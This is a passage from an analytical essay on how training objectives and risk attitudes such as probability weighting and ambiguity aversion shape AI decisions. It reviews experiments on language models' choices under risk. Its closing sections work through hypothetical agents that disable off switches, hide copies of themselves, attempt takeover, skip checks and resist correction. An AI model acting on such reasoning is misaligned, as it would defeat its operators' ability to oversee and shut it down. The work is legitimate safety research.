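In standard reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more. The training objective is the expected return, where the return, R, is the total reward from one run of a task:

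J(π) = Σ P(τ | π)R(τ).

Here π is the system's policy and τ is one possible run. The objective multiplies each return by its probability and adds the results, so it satisfies independence. It is also consistent over time, meaning the best policy from the start remains the best from any point it reaches.

This objective penalizes missed gains much more than exploitability. An agent that refuses Samuelson's coin toss, in which it would win $200 or lose $100, gives up $50 on average each time. If reward is proportional to money, training will teach it to accept. But a very cautious expected-utility maximizer also refuses the toss, and training will change it in the same way. Training therefore discourages risk aversion of any kind and doesn't especially favor agents that satisfy the axiom.

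#### Training for the worst cases

Developers who want caution can instead use conditional value at risk (CVaR) as the objective. CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases, such as the worst 5%. It is a form of rank-dependent utility in which the risk function r(p) is zero until p reaches 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1.

An agent that recalculates CVaR at each decision can abandon its own plans. Suppose it maximizes its average return in the worst half of cases. The task has a 50% chance of ending with a return of 10. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a certain return of 4 and a coin toss that returns 10 or 0.

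| | Value of planning or taking the 4 | Value of planning or taking the toss |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 5 |
| When it has to choose | 4 | 0 |

At the start, the worst half of cases is the whole branch where the agent has to choose, so it compares the average returns there and plans to toss the coin. Once it is in that branch, it looks only at the worse half of the remaining cases and takes the 4. Mixing both options with a 50% chance of 10 reverses its preference, which violates independence.

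One fix is to work backwards, applying CVaR at each step to the values of the later steps. The agent then knows that it will take the 4, and its choices are predictable, but it gives up a plan it valued at 5. It is a sophisticated chooser and would accept a loss of up to 1 to commit to that plan in advance.

Another repair keeps the original plan. CVaR can also be written as

CVaR(R) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − R, 0)]/α },

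where b is a target and the agent loses value for falling short of it. In the example, the best plan has b = 10. If the agent keeps that target, the coin toss is worth 0 and the certain 4 is worth −2, so it still wants to toss the coin when the time comes. With the target fixed and a record of its rewards so far, the agent is an expected-utility maximizer.

The formula for CVaR takes the highest of several expected utilities, so CVaR is convex in the probabilities, like the p² rule. The best policy for a fixed set of training tasks is therefore also the best policy for some expected-utility maximizer. Even if a developer trained a system perfectly on an objective that violates independence, its behaviour on those tasks would look the same as that of an expected-utility maximizer.

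#### Training for the best attempt

Some objectives reward variety instead of caution. Developers of mathematics and coding models sometimes count a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Suppose half the problems can be solved only by one method and the other half only by another, and the model can't tell which method a problem needs. If it always uses the first method, it solves half the problems, however many attempts it gets. If it picks a method at random each time, it solves three-quarters of them within two attempts.

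Either way, a single attempt has a 50% chance of success, so an agent maximizing its expected success on each attempt would be indifferent. But training on the best attempt favours randomizing. As in Robson's example, selection acts on the combined result of many individuals that face a shared uncertainty, and that result depends on more than each individual's own chances.

### From the objective to the agent's preferences

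In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Naudé (2023) treats reward functions as AI's equivalent of utility functions and suggests that AI systems may fit economic theory better than people do. But a system does not necessarily choose by the rule its developer uses to score it.

Training can favour one decision rule over another only if the two lead to different behaviour during training. When the result of every action is certain, the p² agent and an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities make identical choices, so neither earns more reward. Even on risky tasks, the two may make the same choices until they face a gamble unlike any they have seen, such as a single decision with enormous stakes. Bales similarly suggests in a note that, because developers apply optimization in a training environment, we might expect a system to resemble an expected-utility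 maximizer mainly in environments like that one.

Reward may also depend on the choice rather than its result. Suppose human raters judge a model's answers to the Allais problem before anyone draws a ticket, and approve of A in the first pair and D in the second. A model that maximizes its expected reward will choose A and D. These choices violate independence over lotteries of money, even though the model satisfies independence over lotteries of approval. The same could happen with any advice that raters judge by how sensible it sounds.

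Evolution may have produced a gap of this kind in people. As Price and Jones point out in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, no organism lives long enough to observe its own long-run fitness, so it has to rely on short-term measures such as survival and fertility. In a changing environment, maximizing the expected value of those measures is not the best strategy. Price and Jones show that giving less weight to good outcomes, as rank-dependent utility does, can correct the error, because growth over generations is multiplicative and a single zero wipes out everything before it.

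Herders in northern Kenya illustrate the danger of choosing only what grows fastest. They keep camels alongside their goats, although goat herds grow three times as fast. Households with mixed herds made up mostly of camels have almost a 70% chance of lasting in the long term, compared with 0.4% for those with only goats.

A trained system could acquire pessimistic weights for a similar reason. In a long task, one serious mistake might end the run. A system that judged each step by a crude short-term measure might then earn a higher expected return if it exaggerated the chance of failure. Its way of choosing would be nonlinear in the probabilities, even though the training objective would still be linear in them.

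## What tests of language models show

Researchers can find out which decision rule a trained language model follows by giving it choices. When a model knows the probabilities and can reason before it answers, it mostly picks the option with the higher expected value, as an agent that satisfies the independence axiom might. Most models also pick an urn with known contents over one with unknown contents nearly every time. Neither result settles whether language models obey the axiom, because few of the experiments offered choices on which an expected-utility maximizer would differ from an agent with the preferences seen in the Allais paradox.

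### A direct test of the axiom

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The models included Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters), Olmo3 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). Some can write out a chain of reasoning before answering, so the experiment could compare answers with and without it.

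To test independence, the researchers asked a model to choose between two options, then mixed both with the same third option and asked again. The score is the share of cases in which the model's preference stayed the same. In their printed example, the model first chooses between $30 and $20. It then chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with a 33% chance of $10 in both cases. The prompt includes an instruction to maximize monetary gain.

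Reasoning raised compliance with the axioms across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that economic experiments on such models lack a sound basis.

The printed example is too easy to reveal the violations of independence that matter. The mixture with $30 stochastically dominates the mixture with $20, so any agent that respects dominance chooses it. The p² agent, with utility linear in dollars, values the two mixtures at $18.98 and $14.49, so it passes even though it violates independence. A model that fails this item has misjudged which option pays more. The instruction to maximize money is also a problem, because a model that follows it by comparing expected values will pass every such item, whatever it would choose without the instruction.

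Random error can also look like a violation. Suppose a model has expected-utility preferences but picks the option it prefers only 80% of the time. Its two answers will disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, so it will score 0.68 even though its preferences satisfy the axiom.

Testing models on Allais's pairs would distinguish errors from preferences. The expected utility of A minus that of B always equals that of C minus that of D, so a maximizer that makes more errors on close calls should err equally often in both pairs. It would choose A and D in 16% of trials and B and C in another 16%. An agent with the Allais preference would mostly choose A and D. None of the experiments in this section reports choices on these pairs.

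### Weighting stated probabilities

Tak and colleagues also measured how Qwen3 weighs probabilities. They offered it a choice between a sure amount and a chance at one larger prize, with the gamble's expected value between 15% below and 15% above the sure amount. With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble where the expected values were equal. Its fitted probability weights were close to the stated probabilities, and its fitted utility was close to linear in money. It had no instruction to maximize money in this part of the study. Without reasoning, models' choices often depended little on the difference in expected value.

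This is good evidence that the model was calculating expected values. But gambles with a single prize can't measure probability weighting separately from utility. If utility is x^ρ and the weight on probability p is w(p), the agent is indifferent between a chance p of winning G and the sure amount

S = w(p)^(1/ρ) × G.

The p² agent with linear utility has w(p) = p² and ρ = 1, so it values the gamble at p²G. An expected-utility maximizer with u = √x has w(p) = p and ρ = 1/2, and it also values the gamble at p²G. The two agents assign the same value to every gamble that pays one prize or nothing, although only the p² agent violates independence.

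They come apart when both options share a good outcome. Here is what each agent would accept for sure in place of four lotteries:

| | p² agent, linear utility | Expected utility, u = √x |
|---|---|---|
| $30 for sure | $30 | $30 |
| 50% chance of $100 | $25 | $25 |
| 50% chance of $30, 50% chance of $100 | $47.50 | $59.89 |
| 75% chance of $100 | $56.25 | $56.25 |

Mixing a 50% chance of $100 into each of the first two lotteries gives the last two. Both agents prefer the sure $30 to the coin toss, but only the p² agent prefers the riskier option after the mixing. A test of independence needs items like these, and they would be inexpensive to run.

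In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) included lotteries with two positive prizes. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries from an established economics experiment and sampled each answer 256 times. They fitted prospect theory to the answers. The theory's weighting function has a parameter, γ, that equals 1 when weights match probabilities.

The theory fitted two of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, too poorly for their parameters to be meaningful. Gemini 2.5 Flash had γ = 0.81, which implies that it treats a 10% chance as roughly 14% and a 50% chance as 49%, a milder version of the usual human pattern. GPT-5-Mini had γ = 2.89 and treated a 50% chance as about 21% and a 10% chance as almost nothing, which makes it more pessimistic than the p² agent.

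Wang and colleagues wanted quick, intuitive answers like those of human subjects, so in these tests they turned reasoning off in the open models and told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini not to calculate expected values. The contrast with Qwen3 suggests that the same kind of system can weight probabilities very unevenly when it guesses and almost linearly when it calculates. To predict how an agent will behave, a developer therefore has to test it with as much reasoning as it will have in use.

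The wording of a probability also affects models' choices. The researchers found the percentage that each model treated as equivalent to phrases such as "highly likely", then replaced the numbers in the lotteries with the matching phrases. Most models' attitude to the size of prizes barely changed, but their weighting of probabilities and their aversion to losses changed considerably. An agent that cared only about prizes and probabilities would not respond this way. The models may have treated verbal probabilities as ambiguous, or read the phrases differently in a new context.

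In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of written outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. They then compared the utility a model gave to a lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The gap was smaller in larger models. This tests expected utility more directly than the money gambles do, because it doesn't assume that utility is linear in anything. But the average gap can be small even when the errors on a few lotteries are large, and Allais violations would be concentrated in lotteries that combine near-certainty with a very bad outcome.

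### Passing under risk and failing under ambiguity

To test ambiguity aversion, Tak and colleagues gave models a version of Ellsberg's choice. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the same prize. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people do. The two exceptions were the version of Olmo3 without reasoning, which mostly followed the order in which the options appeared and so seemed neutral, and the larger Qwen3 model, which behaved erratically.

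Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models sixteen classic psychology questions, a hundred times each. The older models GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B also gave the ambiguity-averse answer every time.

A model can pass tests of independence with stated probabilities and still prefer to bet on an urn whose contents it knows, as the maxmin agent shows. This agent maximizes expected utility when it knows the probabilities, so it will pass every such test and have perfectly linear probability weights. But if it thinks that between a quarter and three-quarters of the balls in the unknown urn are red, it values a $30 bet on red at $7.50 from that urn and $15 from the known one, where half the balls are red. So it chooses the known urn every time. A high score on independence with known probabilities is therefore no evidence about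 whether a model satisfies the sure-thing principle, the axiom's counterpart for unknown probabilities.

An expected-utility maximizer could also produce the urn results, so they do not establish that language models are like the maxmin agent. If it thinks red and black equally likely, it is indifferent between the urns and can break the tie by picking the known one every time. Elga and Gustafsson's money pump does not work on such an agent. In the version of the urn question that Tak and colleagues print, only red wins, so a model could also suspect that someone had stocked the unknown urn with black balls. Bini and colleagues adapted Ellsberg's pair of questions, in which people bet on each colour. That design rules out a simple suspicion about one colour, but not tie-breaking.

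Raising the prize on the unknown urn would show whether a model picks the known urn only to break a tie. If a red ball from the unknown urn paid $31 instead of $30, a maximizer with even beliefs would switch to it, while the maxmin agent above would not switch until the prize passed $60. The prize at which a model switches would measure how much it would pay to avoid ambiguity, and so how much a trader could hope to take from it. Letting the model choose its colour after seeing the urns would also remove most of its reason to suspect that the unknown urn is rigged.

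### What the choices leave open

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report that independence is a weak point for all twelve models they tested. They mean the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns how the menu of available options affects choice, not the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom.

The researchers had models choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and answer with a single letter and no reasoning. They then added a third portfolio that was worse than both. Adding it should not change the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. On the researchers' index, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15.

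Buchanan and Foster call this the weakest axiom, but eleven of the twelve models scored even lower on a simpler test, in which both options were the same portfolio. The models still strongly favoured one of the labels, usually the first. A model that chooses by position will look inconsistent on almost any test that doesn't swap the order of the options and average the results. Buchanan and Foster made this correction for their other measures, and the models then ranked portfolios consistently and never preferred one with a lower return and more risk.

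All twelve models were risk-averse. Their choices roughly fitted a quadratic utility function, which gives each portfolio the value μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the degree of risk aversion. A p² agent with linear utility would value a portfolio with bell-shaped returns at about μ − 0.56σ, so its indifference curves on a graph of return against risk would be straight lines. The models' curves bent upwards, as they would under quadratic utility. This is evidence for expected utility over a p² agent with linear utility, but a rank-dependent agent with a curved utility function could have similar curves.

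Helzner explains why this sort of ambiguity is hard to remove. An agent's choices depend on its beliefs, its utilities and how reliably it acts on them. Helzner simulated expected-utility maximizers that make errors, then tried to estimate all three from their choices. Reliability could be estimated well, but a wide range of beliefs and utilities fitted the choices almost equally well, because a stronger belief in a good outcome has much the same effect as a higher utility for it.

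When Helzner replaced 25 of 50 choices with gambles that had stated probabilities, the range of plausible utilities narrowed by less than 1%, even though such gambles leave no beliefs to estimate. More data could still help, since the utilities are recoverable in principle. But a few hundred choices may be too few to find the source of a violation, even if the analyst already knows the general form of the agent's rule.

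Testing real models is harder because nobody knows the form of their decision rule. Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 300 choices at each of five temperature settings, which control how random a model's answers are. Some of the choices involved urns with unknown contents. Helzner warns that this is not a test of ambiguity aversion, because the analysis assumes expected utility. A model that avoided ambiguous urns would look like one with pessimistic beliefs or a high error rate. Allais choices require the same caution because, as Levi argued, they can come from gaps in a model's preferences as well as from a failure of independence.

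### Whether the answers reveal preferences

Language models usually have nothing to win or lose when they answer questions about lotteries. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 whether it preferred $20 or $30 and printed its reasoning. The reasoning was that the model can't receive money, that the question might be a test, and that the answer should be "Indifferent". The model then answered that it preferred the $30. Neither the reasoning nor the answer is good evidence of what such a model would do as an agent with a budget to spend.

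Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, the doubling coin-toss game that Bernoulli and Cramer analysed. The game's expected payout is infinite, yet 26 models named a finite price, and the median was $10, which looks like ordinary human caution.

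The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected payout to $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that figure. The limit can only lower what a player receives, so an agent that respects dominance should never pay more for the limited game than for the original. But half of the finite bids in the original game were $10 or less, so at least eleven models must have offered about twice as much or more for the limited game.

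No expected-utility maximizer or rank-dependent agent would bid this way. The most likely explanation is that the models used two procedures. They calculated the expected value when it was finite and gave a number that sounded reasonable when it was infinite. Prompting the models to think as a human would, or training them to follow instructions, often lowered the bids, but most of the pattern remained. So a cautious answer to one question is weak evidence that a model follows a cautious rule.

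Models could produce similar results by recalling the published puzzles. The St. Petersburg game, Ellsberg's urns and the prospect-theory questions appear in many textbooks along with the usual human answers. Bini and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but more accurate answers to questions about probability. They suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible, though recall of famous examples would also fit the trend. Their prompt also asked the models to choose before writing out any reasoning.

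Some of these questions do not test the axiom. To test for probability weighting, Bini and colleagues adapted a pair of questions on which people tend to prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a sure 5, but prefer a sure loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. GPT-4 gave the answer they class as rational 92% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never gave that answer or the usual human one. But the human pattern is compatible with expected utility theory if, above the person's current wealth, each extra dollar adds more utility than the last and, below it, each extra dollar adds less.

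A model's attitude to risk can also change with a sentence of context. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 to imagine feeling afraid, it almost never gambled, and its fitted weights fell far below the stated probabilities, much like those of a very pessimistic rank-dependent agent. When they told it to imagine anger, it accepted gambles worth less than the sure amount. Both kinds of prompt also slightly reduced its compliance with the axioms. Someone who controls part of a model's prompt could exploit this by buying a gamble from the model at a low price while it acts afraid and selling it back at a higher price while it acts angry, which would be easier than using a money pump.

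It is unclear how far these results apply to the most capable systems. The strongest models in these experiments, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-Mini, answered without reasoning or were barred from calculating expected values. The reasoning models that Tak and colleagues allowed to calculate had at most 8 billion parameters. If the trend holds, a frontier model allowed to reason will choose by expected value in small money gambles, but we would still know little about how it chooses when expected values are hard to compute.

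### Training an attitude to risk

Developers can change a model's attitude to risk by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 32 examples of cautious choices, and it then chose cautiously.

Buchanan and Foster aimed for a specific degree of caution, set by the parameter β in a utility function. They calculated how strongly an agent with a given β should favour one portfolio over another, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match those odds. On pairs of portfolios that the model had not seen in training, its measured β was 0.000087 for an almost risk-neutral target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a more cautious target of 0.0045.

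The difference in β is large enough to change what the model would buy. For example, an agent with the lower β prefers a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 40% to one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while an agent with the higher β has the opposite preference. Training also nearly removed the model's bias towards one label, so training can easily fix at least some of the inconsistency in untrained models.

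The target in this experiment was an expected-utility rule, but the method works with any rule that gives each option a number. A developer could deliberately try to train a model to violate independence by using the p² formula to calculate the target odds. Imprecise training could also produce such a model by accident. Suppose every training example rewards taking a sure $30 over an even chance of $100. The p² agent and the maximizer with u = √x would both take the $30, so the developer would have to test lotteries with a shared good outcome to find out which one the model resembled.

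It is harder to show that caution learned on small stakes would hold at much larger ones. Buchanan and Foster's test portfolios used the same wording as the training ones and came from the same grid, with returns between 2% and 18%, so success on them shows that the model learned a rule for that task. Forethought's proposal to make AIs risk-averse needs them to stay cautious when they could gain vastly more than any amount they met in training, and when they are acting in the world instead of picking a lettered option. Two agents can make the same choices on small bets but different ones on large bets. Suppose one expected-utility maximizer has u = √x for every amount of money x, and another has the same utility up to $1,000 but gains nothing from any further money. They make the same choices whenever no prize exceeds $1,000. But if a developer offers them a sure $1,000 or a 1% chance of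 $1 billion, the first gambles and the second takes the sure amount.

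## Effects on the pursuit of power, resources and survival

A trained AI can usually achieve more if it keeps running and controls more resources, whatever decision rule it follows. Giving up the independence axiom leaves the motive to pursue survival and resources in place, but changes how much the agent will sacrifice for a better chance of success. The p² agent cares less than an expected-utility maximizer about improving a plan that is unlikely to work, and more about removing the last risk to a plan that will probably work, which could be the risk that someone switches the agent off.

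### What the argument assumes

In the standard version of the argument, given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as self-preservation because these would raise their chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help them. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value other things. Predicting a catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that agents will seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

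Predicting what an agent will pursue requires some assumption about how it chooses, but a weaker one than expected utility maximization is enough. Suppose a plan either succeeds or fails, and the agent prefers success. An option with a 60% chance of success stochastically dominates one with a 50% chance, so any agent that respects dominance prefers the 60% option, whether or not it satisfies independence. The maxmin agent also prefers an option that has a higher chance of success under every distribution it considers. So if staying switched on raises the chance of success and has no downside, all these agents want to stay on.

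This is proved only for cases where resisting shutdown has no downside for the agent. That restriction is important because it leaves out the risks of resisting and anything else the agent cares about, such as keeping a promise or obeying an instruction.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a related argument that human override is an obstacle to any goal that requires the agent to keep operating. The argument doesn't depend on which goals AI systems are likely to have, and the dominance reasoning suggests that it doesn't depend on independence either. But it shows only that such an agent has a motive to avoid override, not how strong that motive is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that self-preservation implies catastrophic resistance to shutdown only with substantial extra assumptions, including some about situations in which the agent's acts would cause a catastrophe.

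### When more options are worth having

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. One situation gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery that the other does. An expected-utility maximizer never prefers the situation with less power, because any lottery it would choose there is also available in the situation with more power.

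The sophisticated p² agent sometimes prefers to have fewer options. For example, it would pay to cancel the trader's offer to swap its sure $1 million for the gamble, although the offer only adds to the lotteries it could bring about. Tarsney's result therefore does not extend to every agent that violates independence.

A resolute p² agent has no such reason to give up options, since it can adopt any plan and keep to it. One of Tarsney's stronger results also extends to this agent. Suppose a situation expands the available lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. The agent can now get the lottery it would have picked before, but with a little probability moved from the worst outcome to the best. The new lottery dominates the old one, so the agent strictly prefers the more powerful situation.

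Tarsney also proves that no general ranking of situations by power can predict every choice, because agents with different goals want different kinds of power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, with utilities rescaled to 0, m and 1. One kind of power lets the agent rule out an outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 60% and leaves the others at 20% each. An expected-utility maximizer prefers to rule out the worst outcome if m is above 0.33, and the p² agent does if m is above 0.23. Violating independence in this way therefore makes an agent more likely to choose the power that protects it from the worst outcome. If we draw the three original utilities independently from a uniform distribution, about 67% of maximizers and 77% of p² agents make that choice.

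### Retargetable decision-makers

Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), the main formal result on power-seeking beyond expected utility, showed that the agent need not be optimal, or even try to maximize anything, for this tendency to arise.

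The simplest example is a small version of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it, and if it goes right, it can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death gets 10 in only two of them, so a utility maximizer goes right in the other four.

Retargetability generalizes this count. Take a small set of outcomes, such as death, and a larger one, such as the two fruits. A decision-maker is retargetable from the small set to the large one if, whenever its settings make it favour the small set, a suitable swap of those settings makes it favour the large one. If n such swaps always work, and never lead to the same new settings, then for any starting settings

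(number of rearrangements favouring the large set) ≥ n × (number favouring the small set).

The settings could be a utility function, a reward function used in training, or a number that determines the choice. The theorem covers agents that pick at random from the options above some threshold, and even agents that minimize their utility, but not an agent that makes the same choice whatever its settings.

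A second theorem in the paper proves retargetability for rules that depend only on the options' expected utilities, which leaves out the p² agent. The only property of expected utility the proof needs is that a lottery's value stays the same when we swap the utilities of two outcomes and also swap their probabilities. Rank-dependent value has this property too, so a p² agent that chooses among whole plans is retargetable in the same cases. In Pac-Man, where every result is certain, it makes the same choices as the maximizer.

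The link to real training is more speculative. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where a player explores rooms and collects items. An early learning algorithm never left the first room, so no change in the rewards could make it collect a sword from a later one. A better explorer would go wherever the rewards were. They suggest that more capable training methods will be more retargetable in general, and that such methods may eventually produce agents that seek power over people. They add that this need not happen if an AI is aligned with human interests or its decision-making isn't retargetable.

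### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad doubts that counting rearranged goals tells us much about real agents. Designers could replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the AI can do things like count sheep but can never leave. The same kind of theorem would then imply that most reward functions favour entering the network. Either designers could remove the danger this way, or a sensible agent would see that the harmless states are much alike, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

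Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have valued robbing her instead, but it doesn't follow that they might easily have robbed her. Training that reliably teaches some goals would make most of the rearrangements irrelevant. This seems a fair limit on what the theorems can predict, and it applies equally to agents that satisfy independence.

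Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), grants that an AI's desires might be random and asks what it would then choose if it maximised expected utility. An AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. Gallow finds that an AI with random desires is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or lead to more choices later, but finds no tendency towards survival or resources as such.

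The p² agent's caution strengthens its tendency to leave less to chance. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain outcome and a coin toss between two others, and we draw all three utilities independently from a uniform distribution. A maximizer picks the certain outcome half the time, and the p² agent picks it 58% of the time. Whether this makes an AI safer depends on which option is more predictable. Accepting shutdown may leave less to chance than resisting it, but an AI in full control of its surroundings would also leave little to chance.

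### How much a better chance is worth

Suppose success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. An expected-utility maximizer values a plan at its probability of success, P, and the p² agent values it at P². The following table shows what ten extra percentage points of success probability are worth under these rules and two others. One is the weighted-utility rule described earlier, with a weight of 15 on failure and 1 on success. The other is a rank-dependent rule with r(p) = √p, which is optimistic instead of cautious.

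| Rule | From 5% to 15% | From 90% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| r(p) = p² | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Weighted utility | 0.008 | 0.625 |
| r(p) = √p | 0.16 | 0.05 |

These values are also the most utility each agent would give up, assuming it loses that utility whether or not it succeeds. Suppose an agent could raise its chance of success from 5% to 15% by seizing some computers, but would lose 0.05 utility by doing so. The maximizer would seize them, but the p² agent would not. Now suppose an AI has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of being shut down by its operators. If it could disable the off switch by giving up 0.15 utility, the p² agent would do so, but the maximizer would not.

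These are worked examples, not measurements of any AI system, but they show that breaking the axiom has no single effect on safety. The optimistic agent also breaks it, and is more willing than the maximizer to take long shots.

The two agents differ only when they have something besides the chance of success to weigh. Suppose trying to disable the switch has no downside except that if the attempt fails, the AI fails too. Both agents will try if the attempt is more than 90% likely to work, because each wants the higher chance of success.

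The two agents also differ when the AI can either cooperate for a sure result worth 0.25 or attempt a takeover worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The expected utility maximizer attempts the takeover if the chance of success is above 25%, while the p² agent needs more than 50%. But a maximizer that valued the cooperative result at 0.5 would also need more than 50%. Expected utility can therefore provide the same caution about long shots, but without the p² agent's extra concern for eliminating the last bit of risk. Whatever its utilities, a maximizer values raising the chance of success from 90% to 100% the same as raising it from 0% to 10%.

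The p² agent's concern about shutdown also depends on how likely it is to succeed otherwise. Suppose its plan would work with probability q if nobody intervened, and there is an independent 10% chance of shutdown. Removing that chance is worth 0.1q to the maximizer and

q² − (0.9q)² = 0.19q²

to the p² agent. The p² agent's motive is stronger only if q is above about 53%. If q is 30%, avoiding shutdown is worth 0.03 to the maximizer and only 0.017 to the p² agent. An AI with an easy task could therefore resist shutdown more than a maximizer would, and one with a hard task less.

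Making failure less bad would weaken the motive too. If operators guaranteed the AI a result worth 0.5 when they shut it down, removing the last 10% risk of shutdown would be worth 0.095 to the p² agent instead of 0.19. Forethought makes a similar point about cautious AIs that fear catastrophes. In its example, rebelling leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe and cooperating leaves 20%, but the AI can use its pay to soften about half of the catastrophes that follow cooperation. An AI with CARA preferences cooperates because it cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing one. A p² agent with the same utilities would also cooperate, but its preference for cooperating would be slight.

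### Control as a way to reduce ambiguity

The maxmin agent stays away from ventures whose chances it can't pin down. If human decisions are what it can't pin down, the same caution may lead it to take control. The following two cases compare the maxmin agent with an expected-utility maximizer that uses the midpoint of each range:

| | Chance of success under human control | Chance of success if the AI takes control | Maxmin agent | Midpoint maximizer |
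|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested takeover | 40% | 20% to 80% | Leaves humans in control | Takes control |
| Unpredictable operators | 50% to 95% | 60% | Takes control | Leaves humans in control |

In the first case, the maxmin agent values taking control at 0.20, which is less than 0.40, so it does not take control. In the second, it values human control at 0.50, which is less than 0.60, so it takes control. The other agent makes the opposite choice in each case, so ambiguity aversion makes the AI safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

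It also raises the value of a backup plan. Suppose an AI can achieve its goal only if its operators approve, and it thinks the chance of approval is somewhere between 25% and 75%. It could hide a copy of itself that would have a 50% chance of achieving the goal if they refused. If a is the chance of approval, its chance of success without the copy is a, and with the copy it is

a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 + 0.5a.

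The worst case is a 25% chance of approval, with or without the copy, so the copy raises the maxmin agent's value from 0.25 to 0.625, a gain of 0.375. For a maximizer that put the chance of approval at 50%, the gain would be 0.25. The copy is worth more to the maxmin agent because it helps most when the operators are most likely to refuse.

The arithmetic doesn't show which case is more realistic. Today, an attempt to seize control is probably the more ambiguous option, because it would depend on untested abilities and on the responses of many people and institutions. A more capable AI might predict its own performance well but still be unsure what a company's board or a government would decide. If so, ambiguity aversion could make AI safer at first and more dangerous later, but this is conjecture.

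Operators could try to make their own decisions less ambiguous to the AI. In the second case, the maxmin agent would leave them in control if publishing clear rules for when they would shut the AI down raised the lowest plausible chance of success from 50% to 65%. In some designs, a pessimistic AI hands uncertain decisions to a human mentor.

### Avoiding checks and resisting correction

Lists of instrumental goals often include information. Tarsney argues that free information never reduces an agent's power, because it never removes a lottery from the agent's options. But the sophisticated p² agent sometimes pays to avoid free information.

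This could lead an AI system to skip a useful check. Suppose an AI is repairing a server, and the fault will probably clear by itself. If it doesn't, the AI can restart the server, which is safe, or rewrite some code, which would probably work better but might achieve nothing. A free diagnostic would show whether the fault will clear. With the same probabilities and utilities as in the Allais tree, the sophisticated p² agent would give up as much as 0.0099 in utility to skip the diagnostic and commit itself to a restart.

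Here the AI avoids the check so that it will take the safer action. An operator might welcome that choice but would still lose a result that could have been useful for other reasons. The maxmin agent could avoid a check because the result would turn a risk it understands into an ambiguous one. Neither agent avoids oversight in general, since each would accept many other checks. It is unknown how often real checks would have a structure that leads these agents to avoid them.

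The p² agent has a reason to bind itself and to resist any correction that would undo the binding. This differs from the usual worry that an AI will protect its goals, because the agent's goals stay the same and it is protecting a plan from its own later preferences about risk. Researchers also disagree about whether rational agents must protect their goals. Gallow finds a tendency to do so, whereas Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.

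An agent that wants to be bound may also welcome outside control. If the operators offered to block the server rewrite, the sophisticated p² agent would accept and would even give something up for it. Once it learned that the fault would not clear by itself, it would give up as much as 0.65 to have the block removed. Operators who relied on its earlier consent would then face an agent whose reason to remove the block was much stronger than its earlier reason to ask for it.

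## AI designs that plan for the worst case

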